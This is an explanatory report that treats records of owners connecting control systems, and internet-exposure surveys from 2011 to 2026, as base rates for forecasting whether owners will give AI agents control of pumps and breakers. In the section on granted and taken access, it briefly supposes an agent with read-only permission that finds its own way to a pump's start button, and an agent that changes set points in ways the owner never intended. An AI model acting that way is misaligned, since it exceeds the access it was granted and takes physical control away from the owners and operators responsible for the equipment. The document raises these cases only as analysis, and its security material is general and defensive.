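# Base Rates for Giving Automated Systems Network Access to Physical Infrastructure

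## Control systems, network access and base rates

An industrial control system is the set of computers, networks and instruments that runs a physical process, such as treating water or generating electricity. Operational technology is a wider term for hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment, including the heating controls of an office block and the valves of a refinery. Early systems were isolated and ran on specialised hardware, but owners later connected them to business networks and added remote access, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Owners kept making these connections even though security engineers warned against many of them.

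Some owners can now also choose whether to give control of equipment to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out actions through software tools. There is no long record of that choice yet, but a forecast can start from the long record of owners deciding whether to let people and programs outside the plant reach the controls.

### A pump, from sensor to screen

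A town of a few thousand people might have a well, a pump and a water tower. A sensor in the tower measures the depth of the water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in a cabinet beside the pump. The PLC repeatedly compares the reading with two target values, which engineers call set points. When the depth falls to four metres, the PLC sends a signal that switches on the pump's motor, and when the water rises to six metres, it switches the motor off. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action. Valves and breakers are also actuators. NIST calls this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop. The town's loop runs day and night without a person or an outside network.

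People monitor and change the process through the operator interface, which is a screen or web page. The town's one operator uses it to check the level, read alarms, change the set points or start the pump by hand. If the only screen is on the cabinet door, the operator has to drive out to it, even at night. With a cellular modem in the cabinet, the operator can open the same interface on a phone at home.

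That is where a network link usually enters. NIST describes remote access for diagnosis and repair as common at outlying sites of this kind. *Beyond the air gap*, an article in the trade magazine *Control Design*, lists cellular modems and cloud-hosted control software among the newer routes to old controllers, along with the shift to remote operation during the COVID-19 pandemic. A link can also enter elsewhere, such as through a connection that the company that programmed the PLC keeps for maintenance, or through a cable the utility runs to the office so that a clerk can pull pumping hours into a monthly report.

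A clerk needs only to read data. An operator working from home wants write access, which is the ability to change a setting, command or program in the controller. Owners who want only one of these often get both, because the page that displays the water level also has the start button.

### Why controllers obey

Controllers and operator interfaces exchange messages in agreed formats called protocols. A message to the pump's PLC might be an instruction to set the starting depth to five metres. The PLC checks that the message has the right form and then carries out the instruction. In many older protocols, nothing in the message proves who sent it.

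This design was sensible at the time, because the engineers who wrote these protocols expected them to run over a dedicated cable between two pieces of equipment, often inside one building, where anyone able to send a message already had physical access to the machine. As Dodson, Beresford and Thomas explain in *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (2020), many of the same protocols now run on top of ordinary internet networking, still without encryption or authentication (a check on the sender's identity). NIST writes: "Many OT protocols have no authentication at any level." A well-formed message from a stranger can therefore have the same effect as one from the operator.

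Secure versions of operational technology (OT) protocols have existed since the early 2000s. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) interviewed owners and operators in five sectors to find out why so few use them, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers. Upgrading a component to support secure messages can cost as much as the component did. Some protective equipment on the power grid must receive a message within three milliseconds, and operators feared that the extra computation would make it late. They also worried that an expired digital certificate might cause a controller to drop a critical safety message. These worries are reasonable, because the operators' first duty is to keep the plant running.

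Anyone who can reach an older controller can usually command it, though some operator pages require a password, and some PLCs have a physical key, which NIST tells owners to leave in the "Run" position except while someone is programming. Security mostly depends on which people and machines can send messages to the controller.

### Direct exposure and indirect connection

An exposed device is a controller or operator interface that accepts connections from anyone on the public internet. The PLC on the town's pump is exposed if the modem has a public IP address and the PLC, or its web page, responds to outside requests.

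An indirect connection runs through something else, such as an office network, a private link or a supplier's cloud. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK, 2026) makes a similar distinction between internet-facing equipment and equipment that faces an adjacent network. Where outsiders need access, it recommends a brokered connection, in which they sign in to an intermediary that relays the session to the plant. A supplier's technician can then adjust the town's pump remotely without exposing it to the public internet. Only an air gap, the absence of any network connection between the control system and other networks, rules out both direct and indirect access.

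Researchers count exposed devices with internet-wide scans, which send a query to every public address and record which ones respond as controllers. These scans usually miss indirect connections, so they give something like a minimum for the number of connected controllers. Dodson and colleagues put the number of exposed devices at roughly 100,000 in 2020, and cited internet traffic measurements suggesting that this may be a small percentage of the industrial devices communicating over the internet by insecure protocols.

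An indirect connection can allow more control than a direct one. For example, a supplier's private link may have full write access, while an exposed device may let a stranger read only a temperature. Government guidance on record-keeping, *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, advises owners with limited time to give priority to third-party connections, particularly those that can change a component's configuration or control the process directly.

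### Four levels of access

How much an automated system can do at the pump depends on what the owner permits. Four access levels cover the cases.

| Access level | Example at the town's pump | Who changes the set points |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | Software collects water levels and motor current, and predicts when a bearing will wear out | The operator, unprompted |
| Advises a person | Software suggests filling the tower at night, when electricity is cheaper | The operator, by typing in the new numbers |
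| Acts after approval | Software prepares the new numbers and sends them to the PLC when the operator presses "approve" | The software, with consent each time |
| Acts alone | Software adjusts the numbers through the night while the operator sleeps | The software |

The PLC has always acted on its own, but it follows a stored program that an engineer wrote and can inspect. The levels in the table apply to a separate system placed above the PLC, whether a simple scheduling script or an AI agent.

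CISA, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies cover similar ground in their guidance on AI in operational technology. The maintenance predictor in their worked example has read-only access. For "more passive" systems, they suggest putting recommendations through the owner's existing procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with active systems that influence control directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it, and they advise owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. They also prefer designs that push data out of the plant without leaving a persistent route back in. Such designs allow a system to read and advise, but they don't support the two higher levels, which need a way to send commands into the plant.

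The largest technical step is from software that advises to software that acts after approval, because the software gains write access at that point. After that, the approval requirement may be only a setting, and an owner who has pressed "approve" every night for six months can turn it off without any rewiring.

In practice, the levels can be hard to tell apart. An operator who enters every suggestion without checking it is hardly exercising judgement, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can reduce oversight and weaken the skills staff need when the system fails. The levels describe permissions, which outsiders can sometimes check, but not how much attention operators pay.

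### Forecasting from past cases

One way to predict whether owners will let AI agents run pumps is to consider the specifics of the case, such as how reliable the models are, how much damage a mistake would cause, and what a prudent manager would do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases.

Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, illustrates the difference with an embarrassing experience of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum and textbook on decision making. After about a year he asked each member to write down how much longer a finished draft would take, and most answers were around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had matched everyone else's,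 recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. They carried on anyway, but the book took eight more years and the education ministry never used it.

Fox's 40 percent is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor. Forecasters start with the prediction they would make if they knew only the case's category, then adjust it for the details of the case.

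This one success proves little, and Kahneman himself says the accuracy of Fox's figures "was surely a fluke". The general argument rests on a recurring mistake. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, so they anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. The forecaster picks a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for real comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, then places the new project in that distribution. For roads, he used 172 projects, four in five of which had overrun their budgets by 32 percent or less. A promoter who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget should therefore add 32 percent,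 raising a £100 million estimate to £132 million. In 2004 the consultants Ove Arup applied his figures for rail to a proposed Edinburgh tram line. The promoter had added 25 percent to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million, but the allowance based on past rail projects was 57 percent, for a total of £400 million.

Flyvbjerg argues that the method skips the steps where people go wrong. Forecasters don't have to imagine a scenario for the project, which optimism or a wish to win funding could bias. Something similar applies to forecasts about AI agents in infrastructure. A vendor has reasons to predict rapid adoption, and an engineer may find it hard to believe that a careful utility would allow it, but how owners responded to earlier offers of remote control doesn't depend on what either of them expects.

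He also acknowledges that past cases may fail to predict an outcome that has no precedent, and that a good reference class is hardest to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. AI agents are one such technology. The best reply is that the owner's decision is much less new than the technology. The owner weighs a saved trip or a smaller power bill against a risk that has not yet appeared at that site. How far this reply holds depends on whether owners see an agent as one more remote user or as something different in kind, and counting modems cannot settle that question.

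### Which cases, and which unit

The method's main difficulty is choosing the reference class, and Flyvbjerg's own categories provide an example. He classes guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with rail. At the same 80 percent level of confidence, a £100 million guided-bus scheme needs a budget of £132 million if it is classed with roads and £157 million if it is classed with rail. The two kinds of scheme may well differ that much, but the £25 million difference in budget depends on a judgment about where to class a system that is part bus and part tram.

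Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek says it arises whenever we can classify an event in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Part of his answer is that probability always involves both an event and a condition. On this view, P(overrun | road scheme) and P(overrun | rail scheme) can both be correct, because there is no single P(overrun) that they are competing estimates of. This resolves the puzzle about which probability is the "real" one, but Hájek concedes that it leaves what he calls the epistemological problem of which condition a forecaster should rely on.

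The base rate for AI agents depends heavily on the reference class. It would be low if based on American nuclear plants, which must isolate important systems as a condition of their licences, and high if based on solar inverters that come from the factory with remote control. A forecaster who picked one of these without mentioning the other could support almost any conclusion.

The unit of counting can matter as much as the choice of cases. Suppose there are ten sectors with a million controllers each. At least some owners in nine of the sectors have come to accept remote control, and 20,000 controllers across all ten are reachable from the public internet. Then 90 percent of sectors have come to accept remote control, while 0.2 percent of controllers are reachable from the public internet. These numbers are invented, but real ones can be about as far apart without contradicting each other.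 The first is the share of sectors where a norm against remote control gave way, and the second is the chance that a controller picked at random is publicly reachable. They also measure different things, since a sector can run remote control entirely over indirect connections.

Counting by owner gives yet another figure. A utility with fifty pumps and a modem on one of them counts as connected, though 98 percent of its pumps have no modem. "Owners will give AI agents control of infrastructure" could therefore mean that one water company somewhere tries it, or that most pumps in a country run that way. A forecaster might reasonably consider the first almost certain and give the second a probability near zero.

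### Access granted and access taken

The question to forecast is what share of a specified group of sectors, owners or controllers will have granted an AI agent a specified level of access by a specified date.

The count covers only access that the owner granted. It excludes unauthorized access, which NIST defines as access without permission. Examples are an attacker who breaks into the pump's controls with the help of an AI model, and an agent that the owner allowed only to read water levels but that finds its own way to the start button. Both matter for safety, but their frequency depends on attackers' skill and agents' behaviour, and owners' past willingness to connect equipment is a poor guide to either. A harder case is an agent that has permission to change set points but changes them in a way the owner never intended. NIST calls a party that misuses authorised access an insider. This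 case belongs in the count because the owner granted the access, whatever the agent then did with it.

Exposed devices are hard to classify under this scheme. An owner who installs a modem so that the operator can reach a pump has granted access only to the operator, even if anyone on the internet can then connect to it. In *Preventing unintentional operational technology device exposure* (2025), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) judges it "highly likely" that the owners of the exposed devices it found in the country do not know the risk. Counts of such devices therefore include both deliberate and accidental exposure. They are good evidence that owners want remote access and often fail to restrict it, but weaker evidence of what access owners would knowingly give an automated system.

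## Counting controllers on the public internet, 2011 to 2026

Researchers have published counts of exposed devices since at least 2011, and these counts are the longest numerical record of how owners responded to advice against connecting controllers to the internet. Most surveys since 2016 have found between 60,000 and 180,000 devices worldwide, although one total for 2024 is close to 20 million. Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells the results, released its annual report in October 2026. In *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, Geller (2026) reported at the time that hacking campaigns and vulnerability disclosures had hardly reduced the amount of important infrastructure online.

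That is probably right, but the totals are weaker evidence than they look because they depend heavily on how the researcher searched. Even an exact total would not show how many owners connected or disconnected equipment during the year.

### How a scan finds a controller

Every device on the public internet has a numerical address. The older addressing system, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, each with about 65,000 numbered ports that work a little like extensions on an office switchboard. By convention, industrial protocols use different ports from web pages.

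*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a scan in two phases. In the first, the scanner sends a short connection request to an address and port. For example, the modem on a town's pump might pass the request to the PLC, which accepts it. This shows only that something responded, which is poor evidence of a real service, so Censys does not publish these replies by themselves. In the second phase, the scanner identifies the device's protocol and uses it to complete the opening exchange. The PLC may then give its maker, model and software version. The scanner stores the reply with the address and date.

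The second phase matters because many other programs use the same ports. *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core* (Nawrocki, Schmidt and Wählisch, 2019) sampled six months of traffic at a European internet exchange. Classifying the traffic by port number alone produced about 40 times as many apparently industrial messages as using software that checks the content.

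Most people who publish counts search the stored replies of Censys or its older rival Shodan, which launched in 2009, instead of running their own scans, so their results also depend on what the scanning company chose to collect. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, used Shodan, which has no direct search for many industrial protocols. For those protocols, they searched by usual port and by identifying text in the replies, but devices that use a different port and don't return such text are hard to count. Censys estimates that it sees 98 percent of services on the ten most popular ports but 62 percent across all ports. It checks about 200 ports every day and takes nine months to cover the rest, so a controller on an unusual port may go unnoticed for a long time.

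### What scans miss and miscount

Internet providers often reassign addresses, so a pump whose modem gets a new address every month adds one to each monthly count but twelve to a yearly one. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), a study by the security company Bitsight, uses monthly counts for this reason.

In *427 or 4 Devices?*, Cheek (2026) compared two scanning companies' records of cellular routers on British mobile networks. One company listed 67 addresses, and 61 of them were missing from the other's records. Cheek tentatively suggests that the routers' connections come and go, and that each company records whichever routers are online when it scans.

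A scan may also detect only the equipment in front of the controller. Several machines can share one address, and a firewall can block a scanner while letting the plant's usual traffic through. Nawrocki and colleagues found unprotected messages passing over the internet between industrial systems that the scanning projects had not detected. The research project *PLCHound*, mentioned in WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Cyber Resilience*, also found many more exposed devices than earlier counts had suggested.

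Decoys inflate the count. Security researchers run honeypots, which are programs that imitate a controller to attract attackers and study them. Shodan labels the ones it recognises, but Rodda and Mavroudis treat its honeypot count as a minimum because newer or more realistic decoys can escape detection. No single correction works everywhere, because the share of decoys varies by country. For one maker of cellular routers, Cheek found that imitations made up 16 percent of the Canadian results and 77 percent of the British ones.

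The definition of an industrial device can change the total even more. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, found 237,200 devices under Censys's "ICS" label, but only 106,200 when the search was restricted to common industrial protocols. Censys's *Research Report* (2024) counted over 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, but only about 18,000 after excluding building controls such as heating and lighting. Building controls also operate physical equipment, but the smaller number is the better starting point for forecasting the control of pumps and breakers.

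### How Britain can have 427 devices or 4

In August 2026 Cheek searched two companies' records for the port normally used by Modbus, a simple and very common industrial protocol. The first company's scanner completes a Modbus exchange, and Cheek's search for every British address that had responded in Modbus returned 427 results. On the second company's platform, Cheek searched for the product names most common among labelled Modbus devices, all made by Schneider. That search returned four devices after decoys were excluded.

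Both searches were correct. Modbus does not require a device to identify itself, and most of the British ones replied with an error message. The error proves that a device uses Modbus but does not show its make or purpose, so a search for the protocol finds devices that a search for product names misses.

Cheek then combined three companies' records, covering eight industrial protocols and three makers of cellular equipment, and found 1,030 British addresses. Cheek removed 466 of these, including 271 that belonged to one hosting company's own product. The remaining 564 included 273 building-automation systems, 110 cellular routers and only 26 controllers. Umbelino gives a monthly average of about 2,600 for the United Kingdom in 2025, counting each combination of address and protocol. The count of exposed devices in Britain is therefore 4, 26, 427, 564 or about 2,600, depending on the method,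 and each figure means little without a description of the search that produced it.

### Fifteen years of surveys

In the dissertation *Quantitatively Assessing and Visualising Industrial System Attack Surfaces*, Leverett (2011) set out to disprove the "folk myth" that industrial control systems are never connected to the internet. Leverett searched two years of Shodan records for 29 product names and found 7,489 connections, 80 percent of them from three building-management products. This disproved the claim, but the count was incomplete because Shodan then recorded only web pages and a few other general-purpose services. It would have missed a PLC that used only an industrial protocol.

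The largest of the early totals comes from Infracritical's *Project SHINE (SHodan INtelligence Extraction) Findings Report* (2014). Between April 2012 and January 2014, the project ran up to 927 search terms through Shodan and accumulated 2,186,971 hits, each a match between a search term and an address. The total includes duplicates, since one device could match several terms or reappear under a new address. The project also searched for supporting equipment such as backup power supplies and network switches.

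For these reasons, SHINE's two million is not comparable with the counts from later surveys. Its highest count for a single day was 13,498. On the project's last day, the team also recorded responses on the ports of five industrial protocols, including 16,066 for Modbus and 11,553 for BACnet, a building-automation protocol. The five counts total about 36,000, which is much closer to later results, though other software uses those ports too. The team ended the project because it could not establish the baseline it had hoped to use to measure growth.

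For *An Internet-Wide View of ICS Devices* (2016), Mirian, Ma and colleagues ran their own scan of the whole IPv4 address space using five industrial protocols and found more than 60,000 systems. In 2020, Dodson and colleagues put the number at roughly 100,000.

Three sources have since published repeated counts. Kopriva discussed the Shodan and Censys totals in the 2024 article and in *Number of industrial control systems on the internet is lower* (2021), both written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Bitsight publishes an annual study, titled *The Unforgivable Exposure of ICS/OT* in 2024. Censys (2026) compared its own averages for 2024 and early 2026.

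The outlier is *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory. It gives 19.6 million devices and services for 2024. These were on 1.77 million addresses, about 11 per address, so much of the difference from other counts comes from counting services. The number of addresses is still 13 times Censys's total, and a broad definition probably explains most of that. Remote-access services and building-management platforms are common in the data. The figure is not a useful estimate of how many pumps and breakers are exposed.

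| Period | Survey | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to 2011 | Leverett | 29 product names in Shodan, accumulated | 7,489 connections |
| April 2012 to January 2014 | Infracritical | Up to 927 search terms in Shodan, accumulated with duplicates | 2,186,971 hits |
| 2016 | Mirian and colleagues | Own scan in five protocols | More than 60,000 systems |
| 2020 | Dodson and colleagues | Estimate from internet-wide scans | Roughly 100,000 devices |
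| May 2021 | Kopriva | Shodan; Censys | 80,800; 74,200 addresses |
| April 2024 | Kopriva | Shodan; Censys, common protocols only | 111,100; 106,200 devices |
| 2024 | Bitsight | Unique addresses per month, 13 protocols | More than 180,000 |
| 2024 | Palo Alto Networks | Wide definition, devices and services | 19.6 million |
| 2024 | Censys | Hosts running industrial services and tools | About 129,000 |
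| 2025 | Umbelino | Bitsight's method, same 13 protocols | About 170,000 for most of the year |
| August 2025 (published) | Rodda and Mavroudis | Shodan, 15 protocols | 68,243 devices |
| Early 2026 | Censys | As for 2024, less hosts judged not real | About 134,000 |

Surveys from the same year can disagree widely. In 2025, Umbelino counted about 180,000 controllers for Bitsight using 15 protocols, more than two and a half times the 68,243 that Rodda and Mavroudis found, also using 15. The two lists of protocols only partly overlap. Bitsight's includes Niagara Fox, a building-management protocol missing from the other list, and Modbus and Niagara Fox together account for about half of Bitsight's total. Bitsight also adds up every address seen in a month.

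### Real growth and better scanning

A count can rise because owners connect more equipment or because scanners get better at finding it. The scanning service Censys started in 2015 with 11 protocols and now covers more than 200. Durumeric and colleagues report that it finds 794 million services of all kinds on IPv4, up from 275 million in 2015. Some of that increase must come from better scanning.

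Leverett's search for Siemens S7 controllers found 13 connections. In January 2014, Infracritical recorded 3,477 responses on the port these controllers use. Shodan began scanning for industrial protocols in 2012, between the two counts, which probably explains most of the rise. The safest way to measure growth is to compare counts from one company that used the same list of protocols and the same counting rule each time.

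Kopriva's two articles come fairly close to this standard. Between May 2021 and April 2024, the device counts from Shodan and Censys each rose by roughly 30,000, or about 40 percent. An increase in two separate scanners' counts is decent evidence of real growth. But Shodan's count jumped soon after the 2021 article and then hovered around 100,000, and a change in scanning could also cause a sudden jump. Most of the increase was in Modbus devices, where the scanners' counts differ most. In April 2024 Censys found 54,770 Modbus devices, Shodan 33,036, and Shadowserver, another scanning service, about 6,300.

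Bitsight's count grew by 12 percent in 2024 to more than 180,000, which implies about 160,000 at the start of that year. Bitsight expected it to reach 200,000, but the count on the same 13 protocols peaked in January 2025 and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year. An older Bitsight study, according to SC Media, found nearly 140,000 exposed systems in 2019 and fewer than 100,000 in June 2023. A jump from under 100,000 to 160,000 in about six months is hard to believe, so Bitsight probably changed its method between the two studies.

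Decoys (honeypots) could account for the whole increase in 2024. Cheek cites research that found apparent honeypots rose from about 15 percent of the industrial devices visible on one scanning platform in April 2024 to 25 percent in January 2025. If those shares applied to Bitsight's count, the number of genuine devices would have gone from 136,000 (85 percent of 160,000) to 135,000 (75 percent of 180,000). The shares come from a different platform, and Bitsight may filter its data better, so this calculation only shows how large the error could be.

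Censys's latest comparison has the same problem on a smaller scale. In July 2026 Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported Censys's first figures, 129,000 hosts in 2024 and 138,000 in early 2026, a rise of 7 percent. Censys then rechecked the hosts, decided that some were probably not real industrial devices, and cut the 2026 figure to 134,000, which reduced the rise to about 4 percent. The published figure for 2024 stayed at 129,000, so the true rise is somewhat larger if Censys did not check the older hosts as carefully. The full report in October (Censys, 2026) kept the figure of roughly 134,000.

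The number of exposed devices appears to have changed by only a few percent since 2024. It probably rose between 2021 and 2024, by an uncertain amount. These counts mainly cover industrial protocols, but modern controllers may also run web servers or send data directly to cloud platforms. Umbelino saw a slow increase during 2025 in devices visible through these other services, so exposure may be growing in ways the main counts miss.

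### What a flat total can hide

The number of exposed devices is a stock, like the water in the town's tower. Its level depends on two flows:

next year's stock = this year's stock − removals + new connections

The number of controllers on the public internet falls when owners put them behind a firewall, switch off a modem or scrap the machine. It rises when someone installs a modem or mistakenly opens a path through an existing firewall. Changes in the total show only the difference between additions and removals.

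Censys's figures went from 129,000 to 134,000, so new connections exceeded removals by 5,000. Treating the whole interval as one period, the same two totals could come from very different behaviour:

| Share of original devices removed | Removals | New connections | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6,450 | 11,450 | 134,000 |
| 20 percent | 25,800 | 30,800 | 134,000 |
| 50 percent | 64,500 | 69,500 | 134,000 |

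In the top row, almost no owners disconnect their devices and few expose new ones. In the bottom row, half of the original devices disappear, perhaps because warnings worked, while other owners expose nearly 70,000 more. The removal rates are hypothetical, but the totals are consistent with any of them.

A forecast about AI agents should take its base rate for granting access from new connections and its base rate for withdrawing access from removals. A flat total of exposed controllers, often read as a sign that owners ignore warnings, could also mean that many owners heed them while others expose new controllers. National figures show some of this offsetting. Between the first and second halves of 2025, exposed Modbus addresses rose by 86 percent in Portugal and fell by 42 percent in Belgium, while Bitsight's worldwide count barely moved. The national figures are also net changes, so each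 combines removals and new connections.

Comparing last year's list of addresses with this year's would not give accurate counts of devices removed and devices newly connected. A pump that gets a new address looks like one removal and one new connection, although its owner has done nothing. Researchers have to recognise the same device at its new address, which is difficult because many devices return little identifying information.

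### Mobile and consumer networks

About 70 percent of exposed hosts, or roughly 94,000, are on consumer and mobile networks, a share that Censys found had held steady for two and a half years. Around 25 percent are on business networks and around 5 percent on cloud platforms, based on Cybersecurity Dive's description of a chart.

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) explains that many of these devices are in pump houses, substations and remote well sites, where a cellular link may be the best or only option. The town with one operator and a modem in the cabinet fits this description. But the 70 percent is not a count of utilities' remote sites, because the category also covers consumer broadband, and Kopriva points out that some exposed systems only run the central heating in private homes.

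Public records for a mobile IP address usually name the telephone company that supplies the connection rather than the utility that runs the equipment. Cheek could link only 11 of the 564 British hosts, or 2 percent, to a named organisation. Infracritical had the same problem more than a decade earlier, when it asked an internet provider who owned several dozen exposed devices and got no answer.

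As a result, scans can barely count the owners behind the addresses they find. Nobody can use them to calculate the share of water companies with at least one exposed pump, although that share would be better evidence of owners' decisions than a worldwide total.

### The missing denominator

Turning any of these counts into a base rate requires dividing by the number of controllers installed, which nobody knows. If, for illustration, the world had ten million controllers of the kinds Censys looks for, the 134,000 hosts it found would be about 1.3 percent of them, or 0.13 percent if there were a hundred million. Umbelino notes that even a medium-sized organisation, let alone a country, rarely finishes an inventory of its own systems.

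Bitsight divides each country's exposures by its industrial energy use, as a substitute for its total number of controllers. It previously used population, but factories and plants seem a better guide to how many controllers a country has. By its figures, Portugal has about 1,100 exposures and 86 terawatt-hours of industrial energy use, while the United Kingdom has 2,600 exposures and 814 terawatt-hours. Portugal therefore has roughly 13 exposures per terawatt-hour and the United Kingdom 3, so Portugal looks worse despite its smaller count. Lithuania has the highest rate of all, though its raw count is unremarkable.

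Umbelino calls the measure coarse. An aluminium smelter uses a huge amount of energy per controller, so a country full of heavy industry looks safer than it is. Food-packing plants use less energy per controller, which makes a country with many of them look worse.

Industrial energy is also a poor match for the devices being counted, which better energy statistics would not fix. Bitsight chose it because it believes most controllers are in industry, but many of the exposed devices are building controls, which are common in offices and schools. In Cheek's British count, building controls outnumbered controllers by more than ten to one. A country could rank badly because its schools put their heating online, even if its factories had taken all their devices offline.

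The ratio may help researchers decide which country to investigate first, but it cannot give the probability that an owner connects a controller. Estimating that probability requires a group of owners whose total number is known, such as one country's licensed nuclear plants or registered water utilities.

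## Why owners connect controllers and leave them connected

Dodson and colleagues followed more than 10,000 individual devices between December 2015 and March 2020 to find out how long each stayed exposed, which scan totals do not show. Most stayed online for years, and hardly any of the PLCs received a software update. The team's explanation is mainly economic: owners save money by connecting a device and would have to spend money to protect the connection, and criminals had so far shown little interest in these machines.

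### Ten thousand devices over four years

Many PLCs report their serial number to anyone who queries them. Dodson and colleagues used these numbers to track Allen-Bradley and Siemens PLCs. Tridium's building controllers do not report a serial number, so the team used a name that the installer usually types in, which was unique for about 90 percent of devices. They then searched old Censys and Shodan records. If a known serial number appeared at a new address, the machine had moved. If a new serial number appeared at an old address and the first machine never reappeared, they counted a replacement.

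Overall, more than 60 percent of the tracked devices stayed connected at the same address for years, and fewer than 25 percent ever received an update. The Shodan results vary by maker:

| Devices | Kept one address | Present for over a year | Updated at least once | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Bradley PLCs | 85% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
| Siemens PLCs | 73% | 40% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Tridium building controllers | 83% | 54% | 22% | 6% |

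The search method understated how long the Siemens and Tridium devices stayed online. In Censys's records, 71 percent of the Siemens devices and 64 percent of the Tridium devices were present for over a year. The address and presence figures also exclude devices that appeared only once, so they miss machines that went online briefly. The figures show that many owners left equipment exposed for years, but they do not give a yearly removal rate, because a device that first appeared in late 2019 could not have been recorded for a full year.

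Owners kept connecting new equipment. Some exposed Tridium controllers ran a software version that was not released until 2019, so the exposed controllers were not all left over from a time when owners were less careful.

The type of internet connection helps indicate which owners meant to connect. Nearly 60 percent of the Allen-Bradley devices were on mobile networks, mostly at fixed addresses, which suggests that someone had deliberately connected equipment at remote sites. Fewer than 5 percent of the Siemens devices were on mobile networks, and they were twice as likely as the Allen-Bradley devices to have changing addresses. A changing address is little use for remote control without an extra service to track it, so Dodson and colleagues suspect that many of these owners connected by accident. The Allen-Bradley devices are therefore better evidence for forecasting what owners will knowingly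 permit.

### Eleven links to the office

These figures cover only direct exposure. The best-known evidence on indirect connections is the May 2011 testimony of Sean McGurk, who directed a cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security and whose teams inspected private companies' systems. He said under oath that in hundreds of these assessments, "in no case have we ever found the operations network" separated from the office network. The two networks had 11 direct connections on average and up to 250 in extreme cases, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011).

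FedScoop's *Industrial control systems at high risk* covers a later conference panel where McGurk, by then working in industry, cited over 500 assessments and again gave an average of about 11 connections. He said some companies had linked the two networks just to share a printer, "because they wanted to save time and money". In every case, he said, the owner had told him that no such connection existed.

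The inspected companies were not a random sample. The assessments were voluntary, with 75 in the year before the hearing, and some companies called the department in after an intrusion. Such companies may well have more connections than others, but selection alone is unlikely to explain why hundreds of inspections did not find a single separate network. It is also easy to believe that owners don't know about all their own connections. In a 2025 SANS Institute survey, 31 percent of respondents had no central inventory of remote access points, according to a summary by the industrial security company Dragos (2025).

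People cited McGurk's testimony in an argument about whether air gaps exist at all. Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security specialist, called them largely a myth. A plant needs software patches, corrected control programs from its consultants and new recipes from its laboratory. If the owner unplugs the network, staff bring these files in on laptops and USB sticks, which can carry an infection just as well and are harder to keep track of. Byres allowed for exceptions at very high-risk sites such as nuclear reactors.

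Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011) is a reply from an employee of Waterfall, a company that sells one-way gateways. In these gateways, a laser on the plant's side sends data to a light sensor on the office side, so data can leave but nothing can come back. The employee maintained that the water sector still routinely used true air gaps, as did many other sectors for their safety systems, but agreed that air gaps were hard to maintain because so many business processes needed live data from the plant.

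Despite their titles, both sides accepted that information has to cross the boundary. They disagreed mostly about whether a network should carry it in both directions. This distinction matters for forecasting because a one-way gateway rules out write access. McGurk's average of 11 does not separate links that only carry data out from links that could carry commands in, so it is strong evidence that plants connect to offices and much weaker evidence that they let offices control the plant.

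### What a connection saves

The oldest reason for connecting a remote site is to avoid driving there. Around the early 1990s, researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency were promoting remote connections to small water utilities. In *Remote Monitoring and Control of Small Drinking Water Package Plant Systems*, Teuschler, Goodrich and colleagues called the approach an "electronic circuit rider", a substitute for an operator who drives from plant to plant. They linked a small filtration plant to a distant personal computer to read the plant's instruments and move its valves. The data logger cost less than $5,000 and the software about $3,000. They expected the main obstacle to be a lack of computer skills.

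Recent savings vary a lot. Suffolk County's public works department saved $182,000 a year in labour by checking its pumping stations weekly instead of daily, according to WaterWorld's *Xylem's Flygt automation and control SCADA solution*. Sending a technician cost $50 an hour, so if each visit took one hour, avoiding 313 visits a year would save about $15,650 per station. In West Dundee, Illinois, ending daily visits to a single site saved about $3,000, according to the software supplier Waterly. Suppliers choose their happiest customers for these stories, so the typical saving is probably lower.

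Some owners connect controllers because their staff cannot visit every site often enough. Samsara's *Cobb Area Water District achieves remote monitoring* describes a small Californian utility that merged with its neighbours after a wildfire in 2015. It went from five monitored sites to 18, some more than ten miles apart, and could not keep up daily visits. A conventional control network was too expensive, so the district bought cloud-based controllers that its operators could use from their phones.

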